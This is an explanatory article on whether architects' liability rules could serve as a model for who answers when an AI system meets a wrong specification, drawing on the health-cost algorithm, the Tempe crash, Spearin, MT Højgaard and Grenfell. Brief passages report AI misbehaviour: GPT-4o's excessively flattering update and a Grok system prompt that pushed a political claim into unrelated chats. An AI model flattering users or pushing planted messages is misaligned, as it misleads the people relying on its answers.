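# Architects' liability as a model for who answers when an AI system's requirements are wrong

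## How architects answer for their designs, and why they are compared with AI developers

Architects' liability is the set of legal rules under which an architect pays for harm that a building's design causes. The rules come from contracts, court decisions, building statutes and insurance policies, and differ by country. They usually make a named person responsible. The drawings for an approved building carry the seal of a licensed architect who is legally responsible for the design, as Common Edge's *The Liability Question* explains, and permits, contracts and insurance are all based on the assumption that such a person exists.

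Since the late 2010s, some computer scientists and lawyers have asked whether AI developers should answer for their work in a similar way. The comparison is a proposal that draws on several bodies of law. It applies most directly to accidents in which an AI system does exactly what its makers specified, but the specification was wrong. Architects know this problem well, because a client states what a building is for, other people design and build it, and the mistake may be in the client's statement.

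### One building, from brief to handover

Suppose a college in Britain wants a new library with an archive. The project would probably follow the Plan of Work, a guide to the design process that the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) introduced in 1963. The 2020 version has eight stages, numbered 0 to 7 (RIBA, 2020).

At Stage 0 the college has no designer. Its staff and advisers decide what it needs and whether a building is the best way to get it. At Stage 1 they write the brief, the client's statement to the architect of the building's purpose and requirements, such as the number of readers, the metres of archive boxes, the budget and a target for energy use. The college approves the brief. Outside advisers can help draft it, and on a small job the future architect may join early, but RIBA is firm that Stage 1 is not a design stage and that the brief belongs to the client's side.

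Design starts at Stage 2, when the architect proposes a concept for the college to approve. If the concept departs from the brief, the two sides either agree an exception or change the brief to match. A requirement can therefore change legitimately during design, which matters to anyone who later has to trace its origin. At Stage 3 the architect and engineers test the concept in detail and make the structure, pipes and rooms fit together. The concept should change little at this stage, and any change goes through a formal procedure. Once the college has signed off the Stage 3 report, the team can apply to the local authority for planning permission.

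Stage 4 produces the specification, the detailed written requirements that the builder works to. For some parts of the building, the design team may describe what it wants and leave the design to a specialist subcontractor. Before work starts on site, the team applies for approval under the Building Regulations, which set legal minimum standards for matters such as fire safety and access.

The contractor builds during Stage 5 while someone, often the architect, inspects the work and lists defects. The stage ends with a certificate of Practical Completion, and the college takes over the building. Lawyers call this formal act "acceptance", and liability periods commonly start from it. During Stage 6 the contractor repairs the remaining defects, and a final certificate, usually twelve months after completion, closes the contract. Stage 7 covers the building's use, when the architect normally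 has no duties left.

American architects divide the work into schematic design, design development, construction documents and construction. In RIBA's comparison of national systems, the American sequence has no stage for the brief or the years of use.

So the client decides what the building is for and approves the main steps, while the design team decides how to provide it. Officials check the design against planning policy and the Building Regulations. It is not their job to judge whether the college has ordered the right library. The Plan of Work has no contractual force, so each project's contracts have to specify who produces what.

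### Requirements failures and build failures

Five years after the library opens, the archive floor sags. If the contractor left out some of the steel on the drawings, this is a build failure, which is harm that arises because the builder departed from the specification. But the contractor may have put in all the steel, working from a brief that described a reading room with tables and chairs when the college had always meant to fill it with rolling shelves of bound newspapers. This is a requirements failure, which is harm that arises because the specification was wrong or incomplete, even though the builder followed it.

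A requirement is any statement of what a building or system must do, or of a limit it must stay within. The error can be in the brief, as it was here, or the architect can introduce it later by turning a sound brief into a specification for a floor that is too thin. The term "requirements failure" therefore doesn't specify who made the mistake.

Software can fail in the same way. Common Edge points out that a design program set to maximise rentable area will reliably produce denser buildings, which is not a malfunction, because somebody chose that objective. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, gave a more serious example in an interview with Alston (2018), in *Memo to CXOs*. A driver in Germany had a stroke that left his hands on the wheel and his eyes open. The car's software checked for signs of sleep, detected none, and kept the car straight in its lane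 until what Bryson called a horrible accident. By her account, the software worked as designed, but nobody had required it to recognise a driver who looks awake and is not in control.

Prosecutors investigated the manufacturer but brought no case, because the company could show that it had followed best practice. Bryson was retelling a story she had heard, but *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson and Theodorou, 2019) also reports that some carmakers have satisfied state prosecutors that they were diligent. Even without a prosecution, victims may be able to claim compensation, depending on the standard the designer is held to.

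### Three standards for the same floor

Architects are usually held to a standard of reasonable skill and care, meaning the care of a competent member of the profession, and the college has to prove that the architect fell short of it. According to Common Edge, architects must make reasonable, informed decisions based on the information available at the time, but they don't have to be perfect. If the brief said "reading room" and nothing suggested heavy shelving, a competent architect might well have designed the same floor, and the college probably loses. If the architect's files included a furniture list with the shelving on it, the college has a much better case.

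Fitness for purpose is a stricter promise that the result will serve its purpose, and a designer who gives it is in breach if the result does not, even without fault. An architect who promises a floor that will carry the newspaper collection has broken the promise if the floor sags under it, however good the calculations were. But the promise covers only the purpose in the contract, which is a serious gap when the requirements are wrong. If the purpose in the contract is a "reading room", a floor that holds up readers is fit, and the college pays for its own mistake.

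Under the third standard, a statute presumes the designer liable, whatever the contract promised. The best-known example is French decennial liability, which presumes builders and architects liable for ten years after acceptance for damage that threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for its intended use. If the library were in Lyon, the college would need to show only that the floor had failed badly enough to put the archive out of use. Even a careful architect would be liable unless they could prove that the damage had an outside cause.

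### Who writes an AI system's requirements

An AI system usually involves more parties than one client and one architect. The provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The integrator builds a provider's model into a product for a particular use, and the deployer uses the AI system in its own work. One company can hold more than one of these roles. The European Union's AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer"; its nearest term for an integrator is "downstream provider".

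Suppose a laboratory sells access to a general language model, a software house turns the model into a tool that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency, and a housing association buys the tool. The integrator, here the software house, usually writes the requirements for the particular use, such as what counts as urgent and which requests must go to a person. The laboratory wrote its own requirements earlier, for the model's general behaviour, without this use in mind. The housing association knows best what the tool is for, so it most resembles an architect's client, but it may have bought a finished product without ever writing a brief. This is an inference from how the roles divide. A large deployer that commissions its own system will write much more of the requirements itself.

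An integrator may also have to pay for a provider's mistake. In InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026), Bryson tells firms that include other people's AI in their products to get contracts that let them recover damages from the provider. She compares these firms with carmakers. A customer sues the carmaker over a design defect, and whether the carmaker recovers anything from its supplier depends on their contract and the supplier's solvency.

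### Bryson's proposal, and whether anyone has adopted it

Bryson compared AI developers with architects in a talk at the British computing institute BCS, which DataIQ reported. She told an audience of computer scientists that they should learn law, policy and how to work with governments as undergraduates, as architects do. She also suggested that maybe developers should be licensed like architects, and maybe some AI products should be inspected like buildings. Her reason was that anyone with enough money and land could once put up a building, until society decided that buildings should not fall on people, and "AI products are now falling down on people, too".

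Inspection has held up better than the other part. Bryson (2020) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI comes about only by design, even when a machine learns from data. Someone chooses the learning method and the data, decides when the system is ready for release, and can document each choice. An inspector can then check the record before a product gets a licence, after a complaint or on a routine visit. By 2026 Bryson could point to audits under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She told InfoQ that these audits examine process, meaning which tests the company ran and how it knew the product was ready, rather than each neuron in a network.

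She now takes a different line on licensing. In the same interview she objected to requiring software engineers to hold a licence, as doctors do, and to giving them a personal obligation for how they design AI systems. She argued that liability belongs with the whole company because one can rarely say that a particular programmer should have reported a particular problem. Bryson and Theodorou had made a similar argument before 2026, warning against blaming individual programmers and calling for any person or company that could not show due diligence to be liable for what its product did. Personal licences and company liability can coexist, since many licensed architects work for firms.

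In *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, Bryson also suggests that the owner is responsible for misuse, and that the manufacturer is probably liable for harm in proper use unless it can prove due diligence and exceptional circumstances. Like French building law, this rule presumes that the maker is liable, but it gives some weight to the care the maker took, which French law does not accept as a defence.

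Other writers have asked whether software work is a profession. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) found that AI development, unlike medicine, has no licensing, no duty to put the client's interests first and no well-defined standard of care. The lack of a standard of care also weakens the comparison with architects, because a court cannot easily measure a developer against competent colleagues if those colleagues have no settled practice.

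American judges have mostly reasoned the same way. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018), a practising lawyer's review of the cases, found that since 1989 US courts had almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors, lawyers or architects. The main exception was Diversified Graphics v. Groves (1989), in which a federal appeals court held a computer consultant to a professional standard because of its superior knowledge. Later courts refused to follow that decision, most of them because the industry lacked the marks of a profession, such as uniform training and state licences. Tobey expected this resistance to weaken as software took over work from people who already owe professional duties, because when a program replaces a doctor, its programmer may be the last human in the chain of causation. That forecast is contestable,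 since a court could equally well hold the company responsible.

Turner has suggested a uniform system of regulation and training for AI designers, and an article in the Law Gazette has suggested a professional code modelled on the one for doctors. Among legal scholars, Bryan Choi has written about malpractice and Chinmayi Sharma about licensing.

Personal licences for software developers have not been widely adopted. Tobey records that in 2012 the Texas engineering board announced an exam that opened a path to a licence for software engineers. The national council behind the exam withdrew it in 2019 after few candidates had sat it. The AI Act regulates systems and the organisations responsible for them, and creates no personal licence for developers. Neither Tobey nor Mittelstadt describes a jurisdiction that has gone as far as Bryson's original proposal, but both wrote before 2020, so one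 may have done so since.

### The decisions a liability arrangement has to make

Anyone drafting or judging a liability arrangement for an AI system has seven decisions to make. Their order matters because there is little point in arguing over how to divide a loss before settling whether anyone is liable for it.

1. How will the parties establish that a requirement was wrong, when the system met it?
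2. If the wrong requirement came from the client, does the client answer for it, or should the designer have challenged it?
3. Must the injured party prove fault, or does the law presume liability?
4. Who signs off the system, and what does the signature commit that person to?
5. When do liability periods start and end, if the system keeps changing after release?
6. How do the provider, the integrator and the deployer divide the loss?
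7. What insurance will actually pay?

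## Establishing that the requirement was wrong

When the library's archive floor sags, the college first has to find out whether the construction or the requirement was at fault, because that decides whom it pursues. A build failure usually leads to the contractor, and a requirements failure to whoever wrote the requirement or passed it on.

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do, has a standard way to think about this. In 1997 Zave and Jackson separated what people want to be true in the world, what the machine must do, and what everyone assumes about the world in between. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation as:

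D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the outcome people want. The symbol ⊨ means that if D and S hold, R must follow. So if the machine met its specification and people still did not get the outcome, either an assumption was false or somebody left one out. Bennaceur and colleagues call R the "requirement". In a liability dispute it is clearer to call R the need and keep "requirement" for what somebody laid down.

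### Five steps, and the records they need

The relation suggests a procedure, shown here on the library.

1. **State the real need.** The college needed a floor that would hold its bound newspapers.
2. **Recover the requirement as written.** The brief asked for a reading room.
3. **Test whether the result met it.** Engineers find that the floor carries the load specified for a reading room.
4. **List the assumptions that linked the requirement to the need.** Everyone assumed that the room would hold readers, tables and chairs.
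5. **Find the assumption that failed.** The college put in rolling shelves.

If the floor fails the test in step 3, there was a build failure. The investigator should still finish the list, because a contractor can leave steel out of a floor that would have sagged even with it. The investigator should also find out when the college first thought of the shelves. If that was three years after handover, the requirement was right when the architect met it, and the change of use caused the harm.

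Each step depends on records that someone has to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access to the system. The other AI records in this table are inferred from the steps.

| Step | Records for a building | Records for an AI system |
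|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | Business case, minutes of client meetings | Purchase papers, contract, stated purpose |
| 2. Requirement | Brief, specification, approved changes | Written requirements, training objective, prompts and thresholds, all dated |
| 3. Test | Inspection reports, load tests | Logs, test results, a copy of the version that ran |
| 4. Assumptions | Design calculations, furniture list | Description of the training data, operating conditions, risk assessment |
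| 5. Failed assumption | Survey of how people use the room | Data on what happened to the people affected |

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A well-documented American case illustrates the whole procedure. The patient data run from 2013 to 2015, and the findings appeared in October 2019. Hospitals were using commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

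*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision. Unusually, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the patients' later health, so they had evidence for every step.

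The need, which was also the algorithm's stated goal, was to find the patients with the most complex health needs. The requirement the developers built into its training was to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm met that requirement well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

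The requirement matched the need only if equally sick people cost about the same, and they did not. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, which the researchers attributed to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treated Black patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated a ranking without this gap, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

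Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the requirement directly by training three new models, each with a different "label", the outcome that a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The models were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence for a requirements failure.

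The system would probably have passed an ordinary acceptance test. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The industry's own checks had the same weakness. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

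The maker could have contested the first step by arguing that the hospital's real need was to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was part of the programme's purpose and that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. But such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable cost would have been a better target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. A court would need documents from the time to decide what the hospital had wanted.

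After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the data, the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper came out, the teams were still working on a better version for a future release.

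An investigator may need less data than that. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* reports that AEquity, a statistical method, could pick out the least biased of these three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Somebody still has to think of the alternative labels and collect them.

### The Tempe crash, where several things failed

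On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the car's design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019).

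The software assigned most detected objects a goal, such as following a lane, and used the goal and the object's past movement to predict its path. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement.

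With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected that she was in the car's path. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also designed the car not to brake at full force if a crash had become unavoidable. The system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip.

The test in step 3 gives a mixed result. The pause before braking and the loss of the movement record were part of the design. The misclassification is harder to categorize, because it counts as a build failure only if Uber had specified a level of accuracy that the software missed. The system was still under development, and everyone expected it to make mistakes.

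Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the system made those mistakes, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But it also called long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people's attention to drift when they supervise a machine that usually works. Uber's design therefore depended on a level of attention that operators were unlikely to sustain.

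A single false assumption explained most of the harm in the health-care case, while in Tempe the design and the operator both contributed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful test for such cases. Someone is causally responsible if their act was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. The act need not be the only or most important cause. The paper treats causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability.

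Uber's later changes support the view that the design was a cause. Uber made the software keep an object's movement record when its classification changed, removed the one-second pause, and allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable crash. It then simulated the accident with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation was Uber's own, and because it tested many changes together, it can't show which design choice mattered most.

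An official investigation may also help a claimant less than it seems to. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Herzberg's family could have read the NTSB's findings, but they would have had to prove them in court with other evidence.

### Where an AI system's requirements are

An architect's requirements are mostly in the brief and the specification. Bennaceur and colleagues point out that the specification of a system that learns from data includes the training data, the learned model, the decision thresholds and the control logic. Prompts can also contain requirements. There may have been no written requirement to treat patients with low medical costs as healthy, but the choice of label had that effect for people who struggled to get care.

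Sometimes the faulty instruction is easy to find. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues trace this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. According to xAI, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, so the model was following a faulty instruction. Because a system prompt accompanies every conversation, the instruction probably also reached many where the topic was irrelevant. An investigator with a dated copy of the prompt could settle step 2 in minutes.

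An objective spread across the training process is much harder to recover. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected a combination of changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. Users may reward an agreeable answer over a correct one, so this could be another case of a convenient measure being used in place of the real need. But no single line of text contained the mistake, and OpenAI offered its explanation only as a hypothesis.

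Step 3 is also less clear-cut than it is for a floor. A pedestrian detector will always miss some people, so nobody can test the requirement "detect pedestrians" until somebody states how often, and in what conditions, the detector must succeed. If the developers never set that figure, the parties will argue after the accident about what it should have been.

General-purpose models complicate step 1 because their providers release them without one stated use. Suppose the tool that ranks tenants' repair requests puts a gas leak near the bottom because the tenant described it calmly. The laboratory that made the model never required it to recognise dangerous repairs. The software house told it to rank requests by how urgent they sounded, assuming that people in danger write urgently. An investigator would have to apply the steps to the software house's product, and then to whatever the laboratory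 had promised about the model.

The records needed to show that a requirement was wrong may never have existed. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who build software on top of existing models. Only five described studying information about a model to assess its risks, and only three described working out who the users were and what would be sensitive for them. The sample is small, and people don't mention everything they do in an hour's interview. Still, the interviews suggest that an investigator will often have to reconstruct the need and the assumptions behind a requirement from memory and emails. If the cause stays unknown, the outcome depends on whether the law requires proof of fault or presumes liability.

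### Looking for wrong requirements before anyone is hurt

Developers can run much of the same procedure before release. Bennaceur and colleagues propose a framework called REAL, in which engineers search for situations where a system fails and use each failure to correct the requirements as well as the software. They tried it on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an automatic brake. The detector consistently missed children, who look small in the camera image. The team took this as evidence that the developers had made an unwritten assumption about pedestrians' size.

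Under the framework, engineers can repair a failure by changing the system, restating the requirement more precisely, or narrowing the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. In the trial, extra training on 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions from 100% to 0% of the previously failing scenarios in normal weather. A separate change, which made the car brake gently when the detector was unsure, cut collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). Retraining on only 50 examples of failures achieved almost nothing.

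These results come from a simple simulation with one learned component. No real stakeholders took part, and the team did not compare REAL with another method, so the trial shows how the framework works more than it shows how well it works. The gains came from familiar techniques such as retraining, and REAL's contribution was to link each repair to the assumption that had failed.

A developer could use the third kind of repair to avoid liability. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish valid failures from spurious ones, which happen outside the conditions the system was meant for. They counted moderate fog as a valid test and extreme fog as outside the car's intended conditions. Drawing this line is sensible engineering if the developer does it before release. A developer that draws it after an accident can recast its own failure as the user's misuse, so the stated operating conditions should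 be dated.

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that the better AI becomes at producing code, the more the result depends on what people asked for. An experienced programmer who meets a contradictory requirement may stop and ask about it, while an AI system may produce a plausible program that implements the mistake. The program may then meet the specification without solving the problem it was meant to solve.

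Their argument matters for step 3 because, if an AI system writes both a program and its tests from the same flawed specification, the program can pass every test without revealing the flaw. Someone has to check the specification against the need, using outside evidence, as the researchers did when they compared risk scores with patients' illnesses. How often AI coding systems build the wrong thing without objecting remains an empirical question, since Sirqueira and Faciroli ran no experiment of their own and a developer can instruct a system to query unclear requirements.

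### What incident counts can show

We can't tell from the available counts how common requirements failures are. Gao and colleagues classified all 874 incidents they downloaded in January 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently and resolved their disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa in the trial rounds was 0.71, which is good agreement after allowing for chance. An incident could fall into more than one category.

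The researchers put 50.3% of incidents under poor reliability or robustness, 32.4% under harmful, biased or inappropriate output, 30.9% under irresponsible or unintended use, and 27.7% under malicious use. No category covered wrong requirements, because the researchers based the categories on concerns developers had raised in the interviews. The health-care algorithm would fit under biased output, and the Tempe crash under reliability. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 50.3% as the share of build failures.

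The figure for unintended use is more suggestive. It includes cases where people relied on a system too much, such as a company that let software dismiss employees without human review. In many of these cases, the developers may have made a false assumption about how people would use the product, which belongs in step 4. Yet in a survey of 86 practitioners, this concern got the lowest average importance rating, 4.21 out of 5.

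The database relies on public submissions and news reports, which describe what a system did and whom it hurt, but rarely what its developers had asked it to do. Ezell and colleagues also complain that voluntary databases usually lack the sensitive internal records that reveal causes. A reliable count of wrong requirements would therefore need both a new category and investigators who can demand prompts, objectives and test results from companies.

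## Deciding who answers for a client's wrong requirement

Even when an investigation traces a wrong requirement to the client, the client does not always bear the loss. A designer may bear it instead if they promised a result or should have noticed the mistake.

To compare the rules, suppose that this time the housing association commissions the repairs tool. Its specification requires the tool to rank repair requests by predicted cost, because the association assumes that expensive repairs are the serious ones. The software house builds exactly that, and the tool predicts costs accurately. Then a tenant reports headaches and a boiler with a yellow flame. Clearing a blocked flue is cheap, so the tool puts the request near the bottom of the list, and carbon monoxide injures the tenant. The association compensates the tenant, pays for a new system, and wants to recover both sums from the software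 house.

### Clients who supply the plans

American law gives the software house its best argument. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the contractor, Spearin, had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard following the Government's plans. A 6-foot brick sewer crossed the site. The plans required Spearin to move a section of it and specified the new section's size, material and position. Spearin complied, and the Government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide, the new section burst, and water flooded the excavation.

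The cause was a dam more than 5 feet high in a larger sewer that joined this one. It diverted water into this sewer and raised the pressure. The dam was not on any plan, and neither side knew about it. But the Government's officials knew that the local sewers had overflowed before, and nobody had told Spearin.

Spearin refused to continue until the Government made the sewers safe or took responsibility for them. Restoring the broken sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. After 15 months of investigation and letters, the Government cancelled the contract instead, and the court upheld an award to Spearin of $141,180.86.

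Justice Brandeis held that the Government, by prescribing the sewer in such detail, had given an implied warranty that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract also required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but those general clauses did not shift the risk to him. He had to report discrepancies in the plans, but did not have to judge whether the plans would achieve their purpose.

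On this reasoning the association bears its own loss, because it prescribed the target and the software house met it. A general clause requiring the software house to "review the specification" probably wouldn't change that.

The warranty covers only what the client prescribes. Brandeis accepted that Spearin might have carried the risk of inadequate sewers if the contract had not specified how to rebuild this one. If the association had asked only for a tool that ranks requests by urgency, and the software house had chosen cost as the measure of urgency, the software house could not rely on the warranty. The rule is still current. Syfert's *United States v. Spearin*, an online record of later citations, lists a 2025 federal appeals court decision that restates it. But the rule comes from construction contracts, and extending it to an AI system is an argument by analogy.

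### Suppliers who promise a result

English law is harder on suppliers. Neuberger (2017), then president of the UK Supreme Court, gave the fullest modern statement of the English position in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*. The energy company E.ON had hired the contractor Højgaard to design and install the foundations for 60 wind turbines in the Solway Firth. The contract required Højgaard to follow J101, an international standard published by the certification agency DNV.

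In each foundation, a steel section weighing about 120 tonnes fitted over a pile in the seabed, with grout between them. Højgaard had to decide whether to add shear keys, which are ridges that stop the steel from sliding. J101 supplied an equation for the strength that friction alone would give the joint. One of its inputs was δ, the height of the tiny irregularities on the steel surface, which J101 set by this formula:

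δ = 0.00037 × Rp

Rp is the outer radius of the pile. It was about 2 metres for these piles, so δ came to roughly three quarters of a millimetre, about ten times the correct figure. The equation therefore greatly overstated the strength of the joints, and Højgaard left out the shear keys because they seemed unnecessary. DNV, which was also the project's certifier, approved the design.

Højgaard finished in February 2009. Later that year, similar joints began to slip at another wind farm, and DNV found its error and warned the industry. The joints at Robin Rigg started to fail in April 2010. The two companies arranged the repairs and agreed on a cost of €26.25 million, then asked the courts who should pay.

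The case went through three courts:

- **The trial judge** (2014) found that Højgaard had not been negligent but still had to pay. The contract required foundations that were fit for purpose, and it defined that purpose by reference to E.ON's technical requirements. One paragraph there stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".
- **The Court of Appeal** (2015) reversed the decision. Lord Justice Jackson accepted that the paragraph, read alone, looked like a 20-year warranty. But he thought it was inconsistent with the rest of the contract, and "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation.
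- **The Supreme Court** (2017) unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. The technical requirements described themselves as minimum requirements, and made Højgaard responsible for identifying where the design needed something stricter. Højgaard could have used a more cautious value for δ without breaching the duty to follow J101, so the two obligations did not conflict.

Lord Neuberger would have reached the same result without the "minimum" wording, and older cases supported this. In 1885 a Scottish court made a shipbuilder pay damages because a ship could not carry the promised 1,800 tons, although the customer had approved a design that made that load impossible. In 1966 the Canadian Supreme Court held a roofing contractor to its guarantee of a weathertight roof, even though the defects came from the client's requirements. Courts generally expect a contractor who promises a result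 to bear the risk that the client's design can't achieve it. But they interpret each contract individually, and in some contracts the promise may cover only the parts of the design that the client left open.

Suppose the association's contract told the software house to rank by cost but contained a promise that the system would put every dangerous fault at the top of the list. The software house would probably be liable, even though the association chose the target. It could have added a separate check for gas and fire while still ranking by cost, just as Højgaard could have added shear keys. The same would apply if the association had insisted on a particular model or a published benchmark that turned out to be flawed.

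A supplier can promise a result without promising perfection. Lord Neuberger leaned towards reading the 20-year clause as a promise about the design, because J101 allowed for an annual chance of failure of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. An AI supplier could likewise promise a maximum rate of missed emergencies. Buyers should also check how long they have to claim. E.ON had only 24 months from taking over the works, so it normally could not have claimed for a failure in the third year.

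Højgaard was a design-and-build contractor, but architects usually promise only reasonable skill and care. Gowling WLG, the law firm that acted for E.ON, points out that the trial judge found Højgaard had performed its duties with appropriate skill. An architect with an ordinary appointment would therefore have won on the same facts. Architects also have reason to avoid promising results because their insurance commonly excludes such promises.

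An AI supplier can end up in either position, sometimes without noticing, because the decisive words may be in a technical annex. *MT Højgaard*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, suggests that contractors add a clause preventing any schedule from imposing a higher design duty than reasonable skill and care. Clients who want a promised result should state that any named standard is only a minimum.

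### Designers who should have questioned the brief

In England and Wales, the *Defective Premises Act 1972* requires anyone who takes on work to provide a dwelling, including a designer, to do it professionally and with proper materials, so that the dwelling is fit to live in. Under section 1(2), someone who properly follows the client's instructions has met this duty, unless they had a duty to warn the client of defects in the instructions and failed to do so. The section does not itself create a duty to warn, which has to come from the contract or the general law on professional care.

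Under section 1(3), a client who merely agrees to a proposed design or material has not given an instruction. An architect therefore can't make an idea the client's responsibility by getting the client to approve it. This would matter a great deal for AI, where a vendor often proposes the measure of success and the customer accepts it. The association gave an instruction if it wrote "rank by cost" into its own specification, but not if it only initialled the software house's proposal to do so.

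The Act protects later owners as well as the client, but a designer excused under section 1(2) has met the duty to all of them, including those who never gave any instructions. Copying this rule for AI would be hard on the tenant, who had no part in choosing the target. The Act applies only to dwellings. In 2022 Parliament extended the same approach to later work on existing homes, and no contract term can exclude it.

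The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, shows what a duty to question can involve. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined the block's refurbishment, for which Studio E was the architect. The client, the tenant management organisation, wanted to save money by using aluminium panels with a polyethylene core instead of zinc. In a passage that the trade magazine *Building* quotes, the inquiry found that Studio E had to determine whether the building would comply with the regulations with these panels. Studio E fell below the standard of a reasonably competent architect by failing to recognise the danger and warn the client.

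Studio E learned of the planned substitution in about March 2014 and, in the inquiry's view, should have investigated the panels urgently. It received the product's certificate in April, but its project architect did not read all of it carefully. The first page gave a reassuring fire rating, but a careful reader would have learned from a later section that the rating did not cover panels in the colour and finish used at Grenfell, and that a fire-retardant version existed.

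The inquiry rejected excuses that an AI supplier might also offer. Studio E pointed out that other projects had used the same materials. The inquiry held that past practice is not good enough when it affects safety, contradicts industry guidance and does not stand up to rational scrutiny. A software house could not safely defend a cost target by saying that other vendors use one. Studio E also argued that it could not assess the products itself, but the inquiry saw no evidence that the firm's project architect had asked a specialist whether they were suitable.

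Another finding is even closer to the problem of a badly chosen AI target. An engineering consultancy had suggested a U-value of 0.15 for the walls, and Studio E adopted it. A U-value measures how much heat passes through a wall, so a lower number means better insulation. The target covered energy performance but not fire risk, and according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, nobody at Studio E considered whether it was acceptable if only combustible insulation could meet it.

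These findings are a limited precedent. A public inquiry can't decide civil liability. Studio E's contract expressly obliged it to seek to ensure that designs met legal requirements, and the Building Regulations and their guidance gave it something to check the materials against. Many AI targets have no equivalent. The inquiry also relied heavily on one expert, Paul Hyett, to judge what a competent architect would have done, and he changed his view of the certificate while giving evidence. Studio E challenged his experience but did not ask the inquiry to hear from anyone who disagreed with him.

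### Clients who interfere or accept the risk

French law presumes that builders and architects are liable for serious defects. A client's involvement shifts some of the loss back to the client only in limited circumstances, which depend on how much the client knew. The country's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2025), applied the rule to a block of flats in New Caledonia that let in rainwater. The developer and its architect were both liable to the flats' owners. The appeal court had divided the loss, with 55% for the architect and 45% for the developer, reasoning that the developer had completed two earlier projects in the territory and knew how the ocean climate damaged concrete.

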